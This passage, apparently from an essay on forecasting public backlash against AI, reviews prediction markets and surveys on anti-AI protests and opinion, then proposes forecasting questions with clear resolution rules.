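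*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) lists three simple benchmarks: one always predicts zero deaths, one repeats the last known figure, and one uses a country's past 12 months as the range of what might happen next. Where deaths are rare, always predicting zero is right nearly every month but misses the months when deaths occur. Forecasts of a national law against AI have the same problem. Predicting that no such law will pass this year has been right every year so far, but it would miss the year one passed.

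ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence and protest around the world, publishes monthly forecasts of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians for the next six months. Even if these forecasts were always right, that would show little about whether marches or elections can be predicted. But ACLED's weekly records of past protests are useful for counting protests about AI.

### Markets on AI protests

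Manifold's prediction market *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?* would have resolved yes if 10,000 people had attended a protest whose main purpose was to oppose AI. It stood at 11 per cent in mid-December 2025 and resolved no on 1 January. That estimate was probably much too high, although one result cannot show this. PauseAI (2026) described a London march of just over 300 people the following February as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. A protest of 10,000 would have had to take place within two weeks, over Christmas, and one that size needs announcements and coaches. Only eight people were trading, and the most successful made 52 units of play money, so nobody had much reason to correct the price.

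A larger market, Manifold's *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030*, stood at 48 per cent in April 2025 and 74 per cent in mid-December, before any of the attacks of 2026. The number of traders rose only from 187 to 191, so the increase shows a change of mind, or a few large bets, among a small group of people who like betting about AI. Manifold's *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028?* meanwhile put the chance of a protest of 500,000 people at 71 per cent. Its rules are broader, since protests about automation count, but it is still hard to believe what the two prices together suggest, which is that if a protest of 100,000 happens, one five times as large will almost certainly happen too, and by an earlier date.

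March turnout gives a rough check. London marches grew from about 300 people on 28 February 2026 to about 1,000 on 21 November. If turnout kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 100,000 in about September 2029, just in time. But Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) put the November march at hundreds. If that meant 600, the same calculation gives 2032. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) described the February march as thousands of people, which would mean turnout hasn't grown. Two marches are also too few to establish a trend, and a sudden wave of layoffs could make the calculation irrelevant.

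The market's users anticipated this problem in their comments, asking whether the organisers' attendance figure or a lower one would decide the result, whether crowds in several cities would be added together, whether strikes by actors or car workers would count, and whether AI had to be the main complaint. Manifold's *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030?* has stricter rules but accepts statements from organisers. It also resolves "no" if there is no protest and "not applicable" if nobody documents one, so both rules would apply if no protest happened.

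Metaculus has asked since May 2023 when concern about AI will go mainstream in the United States. The median answer in February 2025 was March 2026, but in September 2025 Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023) showed 8 December 2026. The expected date had moved nine months later in about seven months. About half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI at the time, so forecasters must have had something stronger than unease in mind, though the word "mainstream" doesn't make clear what.

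Small errors in a prediction market's rules also matter. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* requires a higher figure than the 13 per cent recorded in 2024, but its rules also accept 13 per cent. Another market ranks issues by how many people call them extremely or very important, which is a weak test of salience because a respondent can pick all of them. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* is a better model because it uses Gallup's single most important problem, and its rules cover what happens if Gallup adds a category for AI.

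### Questions with clear rules

A good rule settles in advance what people would otherwise argue about later. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists which kinds of ballot measures count and classifies every outcome as "restrict" or "allow", because a yes vote can mean either. The questions below set similar rules for other signs.

| Question | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
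| Will 10,000 people attend one protest against AI in a Western city by the end of 2027? | The police estimate or, without one, the lowest figure from a national news outlet | Organisers' figures; totals across cities; strikes |
| Will a state other than New York halt new large data centres by the end of 2027? | A law or governor's order in force statewide for six months | Bills; county bans; pauses on grid connections |
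| Will 5 per cent of Americans name AI or technology as the top problem by the end of 2027? | Any Gallup survey, using the largest single category | Adding up categories that may overlap |
| Will a union or church with a million members call for a pause on AI or data centres by the end of 2027? | A first such vote by its national convention or governing board | Speeches by leaders; local branches |
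| Will three Indianapolis councillors who backed data centres lose their seats in 2027? | Defeat in a primary or general election, from a list fixed on 1 January | Retirement |
| Will the United States have a national law restricting AI by the end of 2028? | An act in force that bans, caps or pauses AI development or data centres | Executive orders; duties to report; bans on single uses |
| Will prosecutors charge someone else with an attack on an AI target in the United States by the end of June 2027? | Charges that name opposition to AI as a motive | Threats; damage to robotaxis; anyone already charged over April 2026 |

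The crowd in the first question is ten times the size of PauseAI's November rally. That is large enough to be a meaningful sign of backlash, but not so large that the answer is obvious. A yes to the question about prosecutors, unlike a yes to the others, would be evidence of more attacks and very little else.

Most of these questions resolve at least a year before the one about a national law, so a forecaster can use the answers to update that forecast. It helps to write down now how much each answer should change the forecast. Otherwise, someone who expects a backlash can easily treat a second state's ban on data centres as decisive if it happens, and decide that state bans never mattered much if it doesn't.
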